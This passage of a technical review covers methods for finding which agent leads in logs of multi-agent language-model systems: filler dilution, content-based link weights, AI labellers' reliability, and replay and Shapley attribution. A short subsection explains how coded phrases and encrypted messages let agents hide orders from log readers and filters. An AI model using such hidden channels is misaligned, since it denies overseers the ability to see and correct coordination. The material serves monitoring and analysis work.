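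Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues tested this prediction in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, using networks of 20 agents that discussed topics such as bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. The prompts told each agent how much weight to give its own opinion, 80% for some agents and 60% for others, and to split the rest equally among its neighbours. A separate model scored each statement, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 (against) to 1 (for).

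The agents usually reached a consensus, but not the predicted one. The forecast had a typical error of 0.32 on the scale from 0 to 1. When opinions were sorted into for, neutral and against, the forecast was right 32% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The topic affected the outcome far more than which agents were central. Groups that started mostly in favour of bitcoin could still turn against it, whereas discussions of veganism drifted towards approval. The researchers suspect that the model picked up these leanings in training. If all the agents share a leaning, the group can reach an opinion without any agent leading it.

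The experiment is a weaker test of centrality than it appears. When starting opinions are random, a weighted average over 20 agents will usually fall within about 0.1 of the neutral midpoint, unless the weights are very uneven. A forecast that treated all agents as equally central would therefore have been almost as wrong. So the experiment shows that the agents didn't average their opinions, but central agents may still have had somewhat more influence.

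It also doesn't test message volume directly. The researchers set centrality through prompts, and each agent shared one statement with its neighbours in every round, so no agent could gain influence by writing more often. In these groups, the network helped predict how quickly the agents converged, but not what they agreed on. The time it took for disagreement to halve closely matched the theoretical value, which depends on the connections and their weights.

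### What message counts track

Message volume mainly reflects how much an agent takes part in the logged channels. High volume can coincide with leadership, as it did for Fukui's visible leaders, but it can also come from file transfers, spam or a talkative personality. Volume also excludes instructions sent outside the log. None of these studies compared total message counts with an independent measure of influence in the same groups, so it is unclear how well volume would identify leaders, even in a log without filler.

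Until someone runs that comparison, an analyst should treat a high message count as a reason to look more closely at an agent. Ji and colleagues' count of proposals and METR's count of assignments came closest to showing which agents directed the others, and both required knowing each message's type.

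## Weighting links by what messages say

In the symmetric case, where message volumes don't reveal the coordinator, an analyst can still identify it from the message texts, because the coordinator's messages assign tasks and the filler doesn't. If the analyst can tell the two kinds of message apart, they can give each message a weight between 0 and 1 and add up the weights on each link instead of counting messages. They can then compute strength, betweenness and PageRank as before.

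### Removing duplicates

Deleting exact copies doesn't require judging what messages mean, and on Moltbook it would remove about a third of them. The result depends on where the analyst looks for copies. Suppose the coordinator in the ten-agent example sends each of its ten instructions to all nine workers. If the analyst keeps one copy of each text in the whole log, the coordinator's count drops from 90 to 10, the same as each worker's, and the group looks perfectly flat even though no agent has sent filler.

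Keeping one copy of each distinct message per sender and recipient avoids this problem. If every ordered pair carries the same greeting ten times, one greeting per pair remains, and the Gini coefficient recovers from 0.067 to 0.27. The rule still deletes some real messages, such as the last nine reports of a worker that answers "Done" ten times. It also misses filler whose wording varies, and a language model rarely words a greeting the same way twice unless it follows a template.

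### Scoring novelty

To catch reworded copies, an analyst can score each message by how much it differs from earlier ones, for example as 1 minus its highest similarity to any of them. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GEMMAS*, use text similarity to measure redundancy in teams of agents that solve maths problems. Their Information Diversity Score compares what the agents wrote:

$$\text{IDS}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}v_{ij}\,(1-\text{SS}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}v_{ij}}.$$

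$\text{SS}_{ij}$ is the average of two measures of similarity between the texts of agents $i$ and $j$. One, TF-IDF, compares their words and gives rare words more weight. The other uses the language model BERT to compare their meanings. The factor $v_{ij}$ starts at 0 and increases by 1 if the agents have a direct link, and by 1 if the output of one feeds into a later output of the other. A team whose connected agents all write the same thing scores 0.

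A second score, the Unnecessary Path Ratio, looks at routes through the team's communication graph:

$$\text{UPR}=1-\frac{|\mathcal P_{\text{necessary}}|}{|\mathcal P_{\text{all}}|}.$$

A path counts as necessary if at least half of the agents on it gave the correct answer.

A fully connected team solved 85.6% of a set of grade-school maths problems, with a diversity score of 0.39 and a 0.40 share of unnecessary paths. A team with an optimized graph solved 87.4%, with a diversity score of 0.44 and a 0.08 share of unnecessary paths. Teams with nearly the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how much they repeat themselves or pass on wrong answers.

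Neither score was meant to find leaders, and both have weaknesses as filler detectors. Diversity increases with any difference, so agents that exchange unrelated small talk would raise it. The path ratio requires the correct answer, which an analyst seldom has, and it counts an agent that only echoes a correct answer as necessary. It can also count almost everything as unnecessary in a team that does well. For example, on another set of problems, one team answered 87% correctly with a ratio of 0.97.

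The term $1-\text{SS}_{ij}$ could still serve as a link weight. It would discount links between agents that repeat each other, but it is symmetric, so it can't show who copied whom. Lee and colleagues found that the diversity score generally rose as they gave TF-IDF more weight, so the agents differed more in wording than in meaning. A filter that compares only words would let many paraphrases through.

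A message with new content may still influence nobody. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, gave five copies of the same model a set of hidden mathematical functions to work out from a limited number of test points. The agents had a shared message board but no instruction to use it. Copies of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 mostly worked alone and then posted a summary of their results. When the agents all had the same functions and at least 16 test points for each, none read another's posts. A novelty filter would give these unread summaries a high weight.

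### Sorting messages by function

Whether a message is an order, a request, an answer or an acknowledgement is a better indication of who leads than how novel it is. If the analyst counts only orders in the ten-agent example, the coordinator accounts for all 90 and the Gini coefficient is 0.9, however many greetings the log contains. METR applied the same principle when it counted assignments.

Older agent systems made it easy to sort messages by function. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) recounts that standards such as KQML and FIPA-ACL required each message to declare its function, whereas language-model agents usually leave it implicit in ordinary prose. "The window is open" can be a report, a warning or a request to close it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends restoring the declaration as a field with eight possible values, including "inform", "request" and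 "confirm", and adding another field that identifies the message being answered. An analyst could then sort a log without reading the messages themselves. But the sender fills in these fields, so a wrong label on filler would distort the link weights.

Sorting messages by function doesn't penalize short ones. In one of Eichhorn and colleagues' runs with Google's Argon 4, an agent asked the others to "please HOLD your queries", and they waited for its first results before choosing their own test points. A graph weighted by tokens would give those four words almost no weight, even though they changed what the whole group did. Directives made up 18% of the units into which the researchers divided Argon's messages, compared with 9% for GPT-6 Astra and 8% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Argon also gained the most from the board. This compares groups, so it doesn't show that the agent giving the most directives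 led its own group.

Counting directives is little different from counting messages in groups where almost every message is a directive. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, had agents play 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to avoid being voted out. An AI classifier labelled 98% of what the agents said in meetings as directives, and the share was almost the same for impostors and other players.

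The labels may also be unreliable. Two people who labelled a sample of 50 utterances agreed on 72%, and the classifier agreed with people equally often. When Milkowski and Weninger ran the classifier three times on all 34,882 utterances, only 40.9% got the same label every time. That is hard to reconcile with the main result, since three runs that each labelled 98% as directives must agree on at least 94%. The agents ran on Llama 3.2, a weak model by 2026 standards, and the categories were broad. A narrower question, such as whether a message gives a named agent a specific piece of work, should separate agents better.

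### Counting references, and the Enron emails

An analyst can also ignore who sends a message and look at whom it mentions. Faulkner and colleagues use names and nominations, reasoning that speakers refer to statements they found useful and nominate as the next speaker agents they expect to contribute. An agent can't raise its own score by talking more, so the measure is much harder to inflate by accident than a message count. But filler that mentions other agents still counts, and a habit of thanking the previous speaker by name would spread references evenly among agents.

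A reference isn't a sign of agreement either. The agents in that study elected a leader in each cycle to manage a shared resource. Competitive candidates often received no votes, but in mixed groups they had an in-strength of 63.4, against 82.6 for candidates who cared about the group. The researchers found no significant difference and concluded that the losers kept their voice in the discussion. The 30% gap could still be real, since each setting had only ten runs. Either way, the graph would have been a poor guide to who won, partly because agents also name those they criticize.

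The best-known test of such methods on people uses the emails of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The emails became public, and researchers know enough about who reported to whom to check predictions of rank. Agarwal, Omuya and colleagues (2014), in *Enron corporation*, built a network of who mentions whom to whom and found that it predicted rank better than the ordinary network of who emails whom. The best single predictor of an employee's rank was the number of people mentioned to that employee. Bosses hear about many people because their subordinates report on one another's work.

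This rule gives credit to the agent that receives the message, whereas Faulkner and colleagues give it to the agent named. The Enron rule seems more natural for a group with a coordinator, since workers will report any problems with each other's work to whoever is in charge. It also counts each person only once, so repeated mentions add nothing. But like degree, the count has a maximum, and the agents in a group of ten all tie once each has heard about the other nine.

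A short log may not contain enough mentions. Georgia Tech's *Have You Heard?* (2012) reports that 14.7% of Enron emails contained information about someone who wasn't a recipient. At that rate, about 26 of the 180 messages in the ten-agent example would contain such a mention, fewer than three per agent. Lower-level employees sent the most gossip of this kind, so the number of mentions an employee made would be a misleading sign of rank.

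Other researchers trained programs on the Enron emails to tell from a message's language whether it was going up or down the hierarchy. That may work less well for AI agents. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) compared more than 600 emails and found that language models wrote in a consistently formal and empathetic tone, while people's emails varied more. If a coordinator and its workers are equally polite, tone is weak evidence of rank. Mentions should transfer better to agents because they depend on how work and information flow through the group.

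### Letting recipients set the weights

The recipient can often judge best whether a message was useful. In Zhang and Krishnamurthy's networks, one agent writes to another to persuade it to connect, and the recipient proposes the link's weights for tokens, rounds and reasoning effort. The software then scales the weights proposed in each step so that they add up to 1 for each of the three quantities. The total would still be 1 if every message in a step were twice as long, so extra volume does not add weight by itself.

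An analyst could adapt this rule by letting each recipient divide one unit of credit among its senders. In the clean ten-agent example, every worker gives its whole unit to the coordinator, and the coordinator splits its own unit equally among the nine workers. The coordinator receives 9 units and each worker 0.11, for a Gini coefficient of 0.80. If each agent also sends every other agent 10 filler messages, and recipients value a filler message at 5% of a real one, the coordinator's credit falls to 6.5 and the coefficient to 0.55. With 20 filler messages per pair, the coefficient is 0.42. The amount of filler therefore affects the result unless recipients give filler no credit at all.

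Because the total is fixed, an agent that receives only greetings in some period has its tiny ratings scaled up to a full unit, as much as it would give out in a period of essential instructions. A recipient should therefore be able to leave part of its unit unassigned.

Ratings also depend on persuasion. Zhang and Krishnamurthy found that weaker models sometimes became more central than stronger ones, depending on the roles in their prompts, and that false claims spread further when they came from central agents. Their procedure also selects agents more often from whichever of two types has accumulated more weight, so an early advantage tends to grow. Such a network may correctly show who has influence without showing whether they deserve it. An analyst working from an existing log usually can't ask the recipients for ratings and has to use another reader instead.

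### How much a filter recovers

Whatever the method, an imperfect filter keeps some filler and loses some real messages. Let $r$ be the share of real messages that it keeps and $q$ the share of filler, with the same rates for every agent. If each agent sends $t$ filler messages, agent $i$'s count after filtering is on average $r x_i+q t$. The gaps between agents shrink by a factor of $r$, and the total becomes $rS+qT$. The Gini coefficient is therefore

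$$G'=G\cdot\frac{rS}{rS+qT}=\frac{G}{1+\dfrac{q}{r}\cdot\dfrac{T}{S}}.$$

With 10 filler messages per ordered pair in the ten-agent example, $T/S=5$. A filter that keeps 5% of the filler and 90% of the real messages raises the coefficient from 0.067 to 0.313, most of the way back to 0.40.

| Filler per ordered pair | No filter | Keeps 30% of filler, 90% of real messages | Keeps 5% of filler, 90% of real messages |
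|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.067 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.023 | 0.11 |
| 180 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.067 |

Filtering divides the dilution by a constant, $r/q$, which is 18 for the better filter. If filler also increases 18-fold, from 10 to 180 messages per pair, the coefficient returns to 0.067. Other thresholds rise by the same factor. A single worker needs about 1,440 filler messages instead of 80 to match the coordinator, and weighted betweenness collapses at 180 messages per pair instead of 10.

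Because only the ratio matters, cutting $q$ from 5% to 1% improves the filter fivefold, while raising $r$ from 90% to 100% improves it by only a ninth. An analyst who is unsure about a message should therefore discard it, as long as enough real messages remain to keep chance variation small.

In the symmetric case, even a mediocre filter can separate the coordinator from the workers. Each of the ten agents has sent 90 messages, but 80 of each worker's are filler. After filtering, the coordinator has an average of $90r$ messages left and each worker has $10r+80q$, so the coordinator has the higher average whenever $q$ is less than $r$. With the better filter, the averages are 81 for the coordinator and 13 for each worker.

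An analyst who knows both rates can even undo the remaining dilution. If $N_i$ is the number of messages that agent $i$ sent and $K_i$ the number that passed the filter, then on average

$$x_i=\frac{K_i-qN_i}{r-q}.$$

For the coordinator with 10 filler messages per pair, $N_i=180$ and $K_i=85.5$, which gives back the original 90. Estimating $q$ to within about one percentage point takes a hand-checked sample of roughly 500 filler messages. An error of that size has little effect at 10 filler messages per pair. At 100 per pair, estimating $q$ as 4% when it is really 5% gives a Gini coefficient of 0.25, which is well short of 0.40 but closer than the 0.11 from filtering alone.

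This assumes that the filter is equally accurate for all agents. Suppose it misclassifies short orders as small talk and keeps only 10% of the coordinator's messages but 90% of the workers' reports. Every agent then has 9 real messages left, so the coordinator loses its lead even if the log contains no filler.

### How reliable AI readers are

Logs with hundreds of thousands of messages are too long for people to label, so a language model usually labels them. Its accuracy can be misleading. With 10 filler messages per pair, 900 of the 1,080 messages in the ten-agent log are filler. A model that labelled every message as filler would be 83% accurate but leave the analyst with an empty graph.

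Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 for that reader and 1 for a perfect one. The better filter above would have a kappa of 0.80 on this log. A filter that kept 8% of the filler and 85% of the real messages would have a kappa of 0.70 and still raise the Gini coefficient to 0.27.

Published figures are in that range. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) used one model to label agents' messages by function and a model from another developer to check the labels. Kappa was 0.81 for acknowledgements, 0.69 for disagreements and 0.67 for questions. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where the task was to spot violations of a set of rules, kappa was 0.71 between a model and people, close to the 0.76 between people. Labelling this reliable would be useful against moderate amounts of filler, if models did as well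 on filler as on these tasks.

Models that read messages may do worse than this, because raw agreement can overstate their reliability. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models as judges and found that raw agreement exceeded chance-corrected agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points for all of them. A judge's rank could shift by up to 14 places between benchmarks, so an analyst should test a model on messages from the log it will read. The study also found that consistent judges often had a strong bias towards whichever answer came first or second, so an analyst who asks which of two agents is in charge has good reason to ask twice, with the order reversed. A preference for long answers, a serious problem in 2023, had almost disappeared.

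Different models also make different mistakes when they read messages. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge model agreed with its own earlier verdicts 86% of the time, but two different judge models agreed only 76% of the time. Random errors largely average out over an agent's many messages, but a consistent misreading of one agent's style doesn't, and running the same model again won't reveal it. Comparing rankings from two unrelated models is a better check.

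Reading a whole log is harder than labelling one message at a time. *How good are slop-vestigators?* introduced MessageBoardAuditBench, in which a model receives the logs of a message board that OpenAI agents had used on a German wiki and must report what happened. The researchers scored reports from twelve models against 38 findings from a human investigation of the board. The best models recovered up to 51% of the findings. More time helped some models. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score rose from 29% with ten minutes to 49% with two hours.

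Part of the problem was choosing what to report, since GPT-6 Astra covered 6 percentage points more of the findings when allowed 5,000 words instead of 3,000. OpenAI's models were also less likely than others to trace the agents to an AI company, even after the researchers altered the logs to point to Anthropic. An analyst who relied on one developer's models could miss the same thing every time. The researchers expect models to do well on narrow true-or-false questions, which suggests asking a model whether a given message assigns work and using the graph to work out who leads.

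### Coded and encrypted messages

A reader can only weigh messages correctly if it understands them. If two agents have agreed that a remark about the weather means "start now", the reader will discard the order as small talk. Human readers may not do much better. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models go along with breaches of research integrity, three people and two AI judges labelled the models' responses to requests framed in five ways. Agreement was lowest on responses to the covertly worded requests, both among the people and between the people and the AI judges.

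Content weighting does not work on encrypted messages. Two encrypted copies of the same greeting normally look unrelated, so duplicate removal misses them and a novelty score gives both full weight. The filter then keeps filler and real messages at the same rate, and the dilution is as strong as it would be with no filter. Discarding all unreadable messages would also remove any encrypted orders. The analyst has to rely on when the encrypted messages were sent and what the recipients did afterwards.

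## Weighting links by their effect on later actions

An analyst who can't read a message can still find out whether it mattered by running the recipient again without it. The message's weight is the size of the resulting change in the recipient's actions, so filler that every recipient ignores gets a weight of zero, however much of it is sent. In the ten-agent example, this removes the 72 decoy links between workers and the star reappears, even in the symmetric case.

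Weighting links by their effects prevents dilution by filler that agents ignore, however much of it is sent. A content filter only reduces the dilution by a constant factor. However, effects are hard to measure because reruns are noisy and take a lot of compute, and the simplest test misses a leader whose instructions reach the workers by more than one route.

### Sending and listening

Researchers distinguished informative messages from influential ones before agents ran on language models. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "positive signalling" when an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, and "positive listening" when a message changes what another agent does.

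To measure listening, they proposed the causal influence of communication. The experimenter takes one situation, gives the recipient each message that the sender might have sent, and records the probabilities of the recipient's next actions. Let $p(m)$ be the probability that the sender chooses message $m$, and $p(a\mid m)$ the probability that the recipient then takes action $a$. The influence is

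$$\text{CIC}=\sum_m p(m)\sum_a p(a\mid m)\,\log\frac{p(a\mid m)}{p(a)},\qquad p(a)=\sum_m p(m)\,p(a\mid m).$$

This measure is 0 if the recipient ignores the message, and $\log 2$ if there are two equally likely messages and the recipient always responds to each with a different action. The experimenter computes it separately for each situation and then averages the results. Pooling the situations first can hide the influence, because the same message may call for opposite actions in different situations.

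In one experiment, two small neural networks played games in which each could send a symbol before acting, with new random payoffs every round. The symbols predicted what the sender would do next, so the two seemed to be communicating. But in 89% of the games with two actions, and 99.9% of those with eight, changing the symbol had almost no effect on the other player. The researchers then trained agents that received random symbols in place of the real ones. The real symbols still predicted the sender's actions about equally well, although the other player never saw them. Each agent used the same network layers to produce its actions and symbols, and most of the correlation vanished when the researchers used a separate network for each.

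A content filter would give those symbols full weight. Lowe and colleagues also warn against testing for influence by switching the channel off, because a neural network may fail on an unfamiliar kind of input even if the missing messages contained nothing useful.

### Removing and replacing messages

Nobody can try every message that a language model might send, so current methods compare the real message with silence or with a few substitutes. The cheapest comparison leaves the recorded run as it is. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) scores a part of an agent's history by how much less likely the recorded behaviour becomes without it. For a message and a recorded response of $T$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the weight is

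$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\log p(y_t\mid\text{full history})-\log p(y_t\mid\text{history without the message})\bigr].$$

No model has to generate new text, so sampling randomness doesn't affect the score. But the analyst needs the recipient's token probabilities, and the score covers only the recipient's response, not the later effects of that response.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, rerun the whole team. Their method, E2-Explainer, blocks one link $e$ at a time and compares the task score $Q$ with that of the full graph $G$:

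$$\Delta_e=Q(G)-Q(G\setminus e).$$

The method sets negative values to zero. Many tasks are scored only as right or wrong, so it adds a second signal. It runs the full graph and each reduced graph five times, groups the answers by meaning, and checks whether blocking the link makes them more varied. The score difference seems to contribute the most to accuracy. Removing it lowered accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 79.7% to 75.8%. The researchers used these weights to train a model that picks which links to keep. On teams from four different design systems, the model cut token use by 20% to 26% while average accuracy rose slightly.

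At five runs per graph, testing the 18 links of the clean ten-agent example takes 95 runs, including five with the full graph. Uniform chatter raises the number of links to 90 and the number of runs to 455. Filler that agents ignore gets no weight, but the analysis needs almost five times as many runs when it is present.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, replace an agent's output instead of removing a link. Their Counterfactual Agent Propagation Effect, $\text{CAPE}_i$, is 1 if forcing agent $i$ to give a chosen answer changes whether the team's final answer is correct, and 0 otherwise. A weighted sum describes the whole graph:

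$$\text{TCTE}=\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\text{CAPE}_i}{\sqrt{d_i}},$$

where $d_i$ is the agent's degree.

One experiment tested a team of six GPT-3.5 agents on 500 questions that the team had answered correctly and 500 that it had got wrong. When one agent gave a planted wrong answer, the total effect was greatest in the complete graph and up to 19% lower in a chain. When one agent received the right answer, the effect was 10.5% higher in the complete graph than in the chain. Dense graphs therefore spread both errors and correct answers more, and the team was most accurate with a moderate number of links.

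CAPE measures what an agent could do to the team, which may differ from what it did. An agent that sent only greetings would still score 1 if a planted answer in its name would have swayed the others. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_i}$ also makes the total sensitive to decoy links. If every agent in the ten-agent example had a CAPE of 1, the total would be 0.93 for the star and 0.33 for the complete graph, even though the added links changed no outcome.

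### Replaying a recorded run

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, return to a point in the log, swap one message for another that the same agent might have sent, and let the rest of the team finish. With $m$ alternatives and $\hat Q_j$ the average final score after alternative $j$, the credit is

$$\hat A_j=\hat Q_j-\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k\ne j}\hat Q_k .$$

Scores from replays are provably correct on average if the log contains everything that can affect the rest of the run. On a two-agent maths team, a ranking of alternatives from four replays each had a correlation of 0.69 with a ranking from 16 new replays. The correlation was 0.29 for a model trained to predict the scores.

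Chen and colleagues argue that deleting an agent's message gives a distorted estimate of the message's credit. Later agents normally see the message word for word in their prompts. Without it, they read prompts that rarely occur in normal runs, so the result depends partly on how they handle the gap. More reruns don't remove this distortion. It is the same for every message the agent might have sent at that point, so it doesn't change how those messages rank. But it differs from one point to another, so it can bias comparisons between agents.

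In a three-agent maths team, they compared the average score with the first agent's message to the score with an empty one. At the 52 points where the message had a strong influence and its alternatives differed in value, the difference averaged only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its absolute value averaged 0.20, though some of that must be chance, because each average with a message came from 16 runs.

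Chen and colleagues describe as a bias something close to what an analyst wants to know, which is how much the agent's presence matters. Their own credit compares a message only with others the same agent could have sent. A coordinator therefore gets no credit if all its possible instructions would work equally well, even if the team would fail without it. Replacing messages is the right test for training an agent to write better ones, but an analyst looking for a leader should also test what happens when the agent sends nothing.

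### The effect of any message and the effect of this one

Silence has its own problem, because a recipient may react to the mere presence of a message. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, separate the two effects by adding a third condition, in which the recipient gets a message of similar length that the sender wrote about a different problem. If $U$ is accuracy,

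$$U_{\text{real}}-U_{\text{none}}=(U_{\text{other}}-U_{\text{none}})+(U_{\text{real}}-U_{\text{other}}).$$

The first bracket is the effect of having any message, and the second is the effect of this particular message. The table gives both in percentage points for two Qwen3 model sizes.

| Model and maths problems | Total effect | Any message | This message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, grade school | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
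| 8B, grade school | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| 4B, competition | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| 8B, competition | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In the first row, a simple removal test would show little effect from the message because two sizeable effects nearly cancelled out. In the last row, a message about a different problem would have produced most of the benefit. Each result rests on only 40 to 100 problems, and several of the smaller effects could be zero. The messages were also internal model states rather than text, so the numbers may not apply to ordinary logs.

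Zhang and Emu also let the recipient write a message to itself. On the grade-school problems, the smaller model did about as well with its own message as with the sender's, scoring 2 points higher with its own, which is within the margin of error. The content was useful, but it didn't have to come from another agent.

Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong but Useful*, ran a similar check on text. Five agents each proposed an answer, and a sixth read all five proposals and gave its own. They removed proposals one at a time, and in a separate test replaced them with neutral text of the same word count. For a group of proposals that had wrong answers but had seemed helpful, accuracy was 25.5 points higher with the real text than with the proposal removed and 20.0 points higher than with neutral text, so most of the benefit came from the content.

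One example shows that a message's correctness can be a poor guide to its influence. All five proposals for a problem about rolling metal were wrong, yet the final agent, given all five, answered correctly in 13 of 40 runs. It never succeeded in 20 runs without one of the proposals, which contained a usable formula. Removing a different proposal raised its success to 19 of 20 runs. A filter that discards wrong answers would have removed both the helpful proposal and the harmful one.

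The same comparison helps with filler that distracts its readers. Such filler changes behaviour, so it gets a weight, and an analyst who looks only at the size of the effect could mistake a disruptive spammer for a leader. E2-Explainer avoids this by setting harmful effects to zero, but then harmful filler looks the same as ignored filler. Keeping the sign of the effect is better because it distinguishes the two. Swapping the suspect message for unrelated text of the same length also helps. If the recipient does equally badly with either, the content of the message did not cause the harm.

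### When two links carry the same instruction

Suppose a worker needs an instruction and receives it from two agents. If either message is removed, the worker still has the other, so a test that removes one link at a time gives both links a weight of zero, as it would for two ignored greetings. The worker's dependence on them shows only when both are removed together.

Shapley values, from the theory of cooperative games, solve this by testing combinations. Let $v(C)$ be the result when only the links in set $C$ are present, out of $L$ links in total. The Shapley value of link $i$ is

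$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\not\ni i}\frac{|C|!\,(L-|C|-1)!}{L!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr].$$

The Shapley value credits each link with the average improvement it brings when links are added one at a time in random order. If two links carry the same instruction, whichever is added first brings the whole improvement. Each comes first half the time, so each gets half the credit. *MeClear* (2026) proves more generally that when $r$ items in an agent's memory are interchangeable, deleting any one has no effect, while the Shapley value gives each $1/r$ of the total.

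Duplicate messages can hide a leader. Suppose the coordinator in the ten-agent example sends all nine workers an instruction they need, and worker A forwards it to the other eight. The result being measured is the number of workers that receive the instruction, which is nine if nothing is blocked.

| Test | Coordinator's credit | Worker A's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one link at a time | 1 | 0 |
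| Shapley values, with A's forwarded messages fixed as recorded | 5 | 4 |
| Shapley values, with A able to forward only what it received | 7.67 | 1.33 |
| Block all of one agent's messages and rerun the team | 9 | 0 |

Removing one link at a time shows an effect only for the coordinator's link to A, because the other eight workers have a second source. If the recorded messages are held fixed, Shapley values give A almost as much credit as the coordinator, since A's copies seem to exist independently of the original. If the replay accounts for A having nothing to forward until the coordinator wrote to it, most of the credit goes to the coordinator.

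The problem worsens if every worker repeats the instruction to every other worker. Single-link removal then gives all 90 links a weight of zero. If the recorded messages are held fixed, Shapley values give the coordinator a total of 1 and each worker 0.89. Echoes therefore dilute Shapley values much as ordinary filler dilutes message counts, even though every echo has real content.

Blocking all of an agent's messages still works in this case, because silencing the coordinator also silences the echoes, and there are only ten agents to test. The method fails if two agents issue the same instruction independently, or if another agent takes over as soon as the coordinator is silenced. An analyst can then silence agents two at a time, which means testing only 45 pairs.

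Shapley values don't show which agents are duplicates, either. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) gives the example of two identical models that each receive positive credit, although either could be removed without loss. An agent with a value of one half could be one of two duplicates, or it could have done half the work. Measuring the joint effect of both agents distinguishes these cases, because two duplicates contribute no more together than one does alone, while the effects of two agents that each did a separate half add up.

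Such dependence between messages also occurs in practice. Yang and colleagues found that the effect of one proposal on the Gemma model typically changed by around 15 percentage points when another proposal was present. For a second model, gpt-oss, they could not distinguish the interaction from chance.

Exact Shapley values require a result for every combination of agents or links, which means 1,024 results for ten agents, about 262,000 for 18 links and more than $10^{27}$ for 90 links. Researchers therefore estimate the values by sampling some of the orders in which agents or links can be added. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a tool for finding the step that made an agent fail, estimates Shapley values alongside its single-step tests. Its evaluation used artificial cases with a known cause. Analysts could also reduce the number of combinations by grouping messages with nearly the same content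 and removing each group together.

### Chance and the number of reruns

Language models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt, even at a temperature of 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. Yang and colleagues ran identical inputs twice and found that one answer was right and the other wrong in 2.1% of cases for Gemma and 7.3% for gpt-oss. At the higher rate, testing each of 72 ignored decoy links once would produce about five false effects. Random differences are more likely when rerunning a whole team than when rerunning one agent.

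Five runs per graph are enough to detect only very large effects. If the team succeeds half the time, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard deviation of 0.32. Setting negative differences to zero gives each ignored link an average weight of 0.12. Over 72 decoy links, this adds up to about 9, as much as the 18 real links would contribute if the team failed whenever any one of them was missing. The problem is less serious for E2-Explainer because it only ranks links. An analyst who wants to add up weights should keep the negative values.

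Detecting a link that changes the success rate by 10 percentage points takes about 200 runs per graph, if the difference must be at least twice its standard error. Testing all 90 links against one shared baseline graph takes 18,200 runs of the team.

The links with the largest measured effects tend to be those whose estimates were most inflated by chance. Yang and colleagues picked out 73 wrong-answer proposals that had seemed to help Gemma and tested each with 20 new runs. Of these, 34 passed, more than the 11 to 21 false positives they allowed for, but the effects were on average only 35% as large as first estimated. An analyst should therefore measure the top links again before naming a leader.

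Measuring effects on the final result is especially hard in long chains. Chen and colleagues split their replays into two halves and checked whether both ranked the first agent's possible messages in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 for a chain of two agents, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. Noise roughly doubled, but the correlation fell mainly because the choice of first message made almost no difference to the longest chain's final score. By their formula, the ten-agent chain would need roughly 60 times as many runs to match the two-agent chain's reliability. Measuring the effect on the recipient's next action avoids much of this difficulty and also detects changes that don't affect whether the final answer is right.

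*llmSHAP* (2025) points out that some guarantees of Shapley values can fail when the model's answers to the same input vary. For example, two identical messages may receive different credit. Storing one result for each combination of messages makes the arithmetic consistent, but a fluke result then affects every calculation that uses it.

### Actions that happen only once

A replay must start from the same state as the original run, but many agents act on things the log can't restore. Chen and colleagues distinguish three situations. If the log records everything relevant, including tool results, memory and which agent acts next, the replay is exact. If something random is missing but the analyst can draw it again from the same distribution, the estimate is noisier but still right on average. If the run depended on something hidden, such as a website that has since changed, they offer no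 guarantee.

Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, are also too risky to repeat. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) avoids repeating them by giving the agent the original tool results during the replay. This is safe but captures only effects that pass through the agents' reasoning. If a coordinator's instruction changed which file a worker searched for, the worker would still receive the results of the original search in a replay without the instruction.

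Scale is another obstacle. For the message board that METR studied, a full replay would mean restarting about 1,200 agents for every message tested. The analyst would have to replay individual recipients instead, and their recorded context may well be enough to show whether a message changed their next step.

### Tracing which assignments agents carried out

Another approach is to read the log and check whether the assigned work followed each assignment, which takes less compute because it needs no reruns. METR did something similar when it traced agents' assignments back to one coordinator. However, work that follows an assignment may not have been caused by it. Like Ji and colleagues' measure of authority, this method gives an agent credit for telling others to do what they were about to do anyway.

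Comparing assigned tasks with unassigned ones removes part of the error. Suppose workers complete 90% of the tasks they are assigned and 85% of similar tasks that nobody assigns. Tracing alone would credit the assignments with 90% of the tasks, while the comparison suggests they made a difference in about 5%. Even that estimate could be wrong if the coordinator mostly assigns urgent tasks, because workers may complete them due to the urgency.

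Hou and colleagues use both kinds of evidence to study how one type of error leads to another. They first look for pairs of errors in which A usually comes before B and B is more common in runs that contain A. Then they repair A in a recorded run, continue from there, and see whether B disappears. They use the untested links to suggest which errors to look for and the tested ones to explain errors. An analyst could treat apparent lines of command in the same way.

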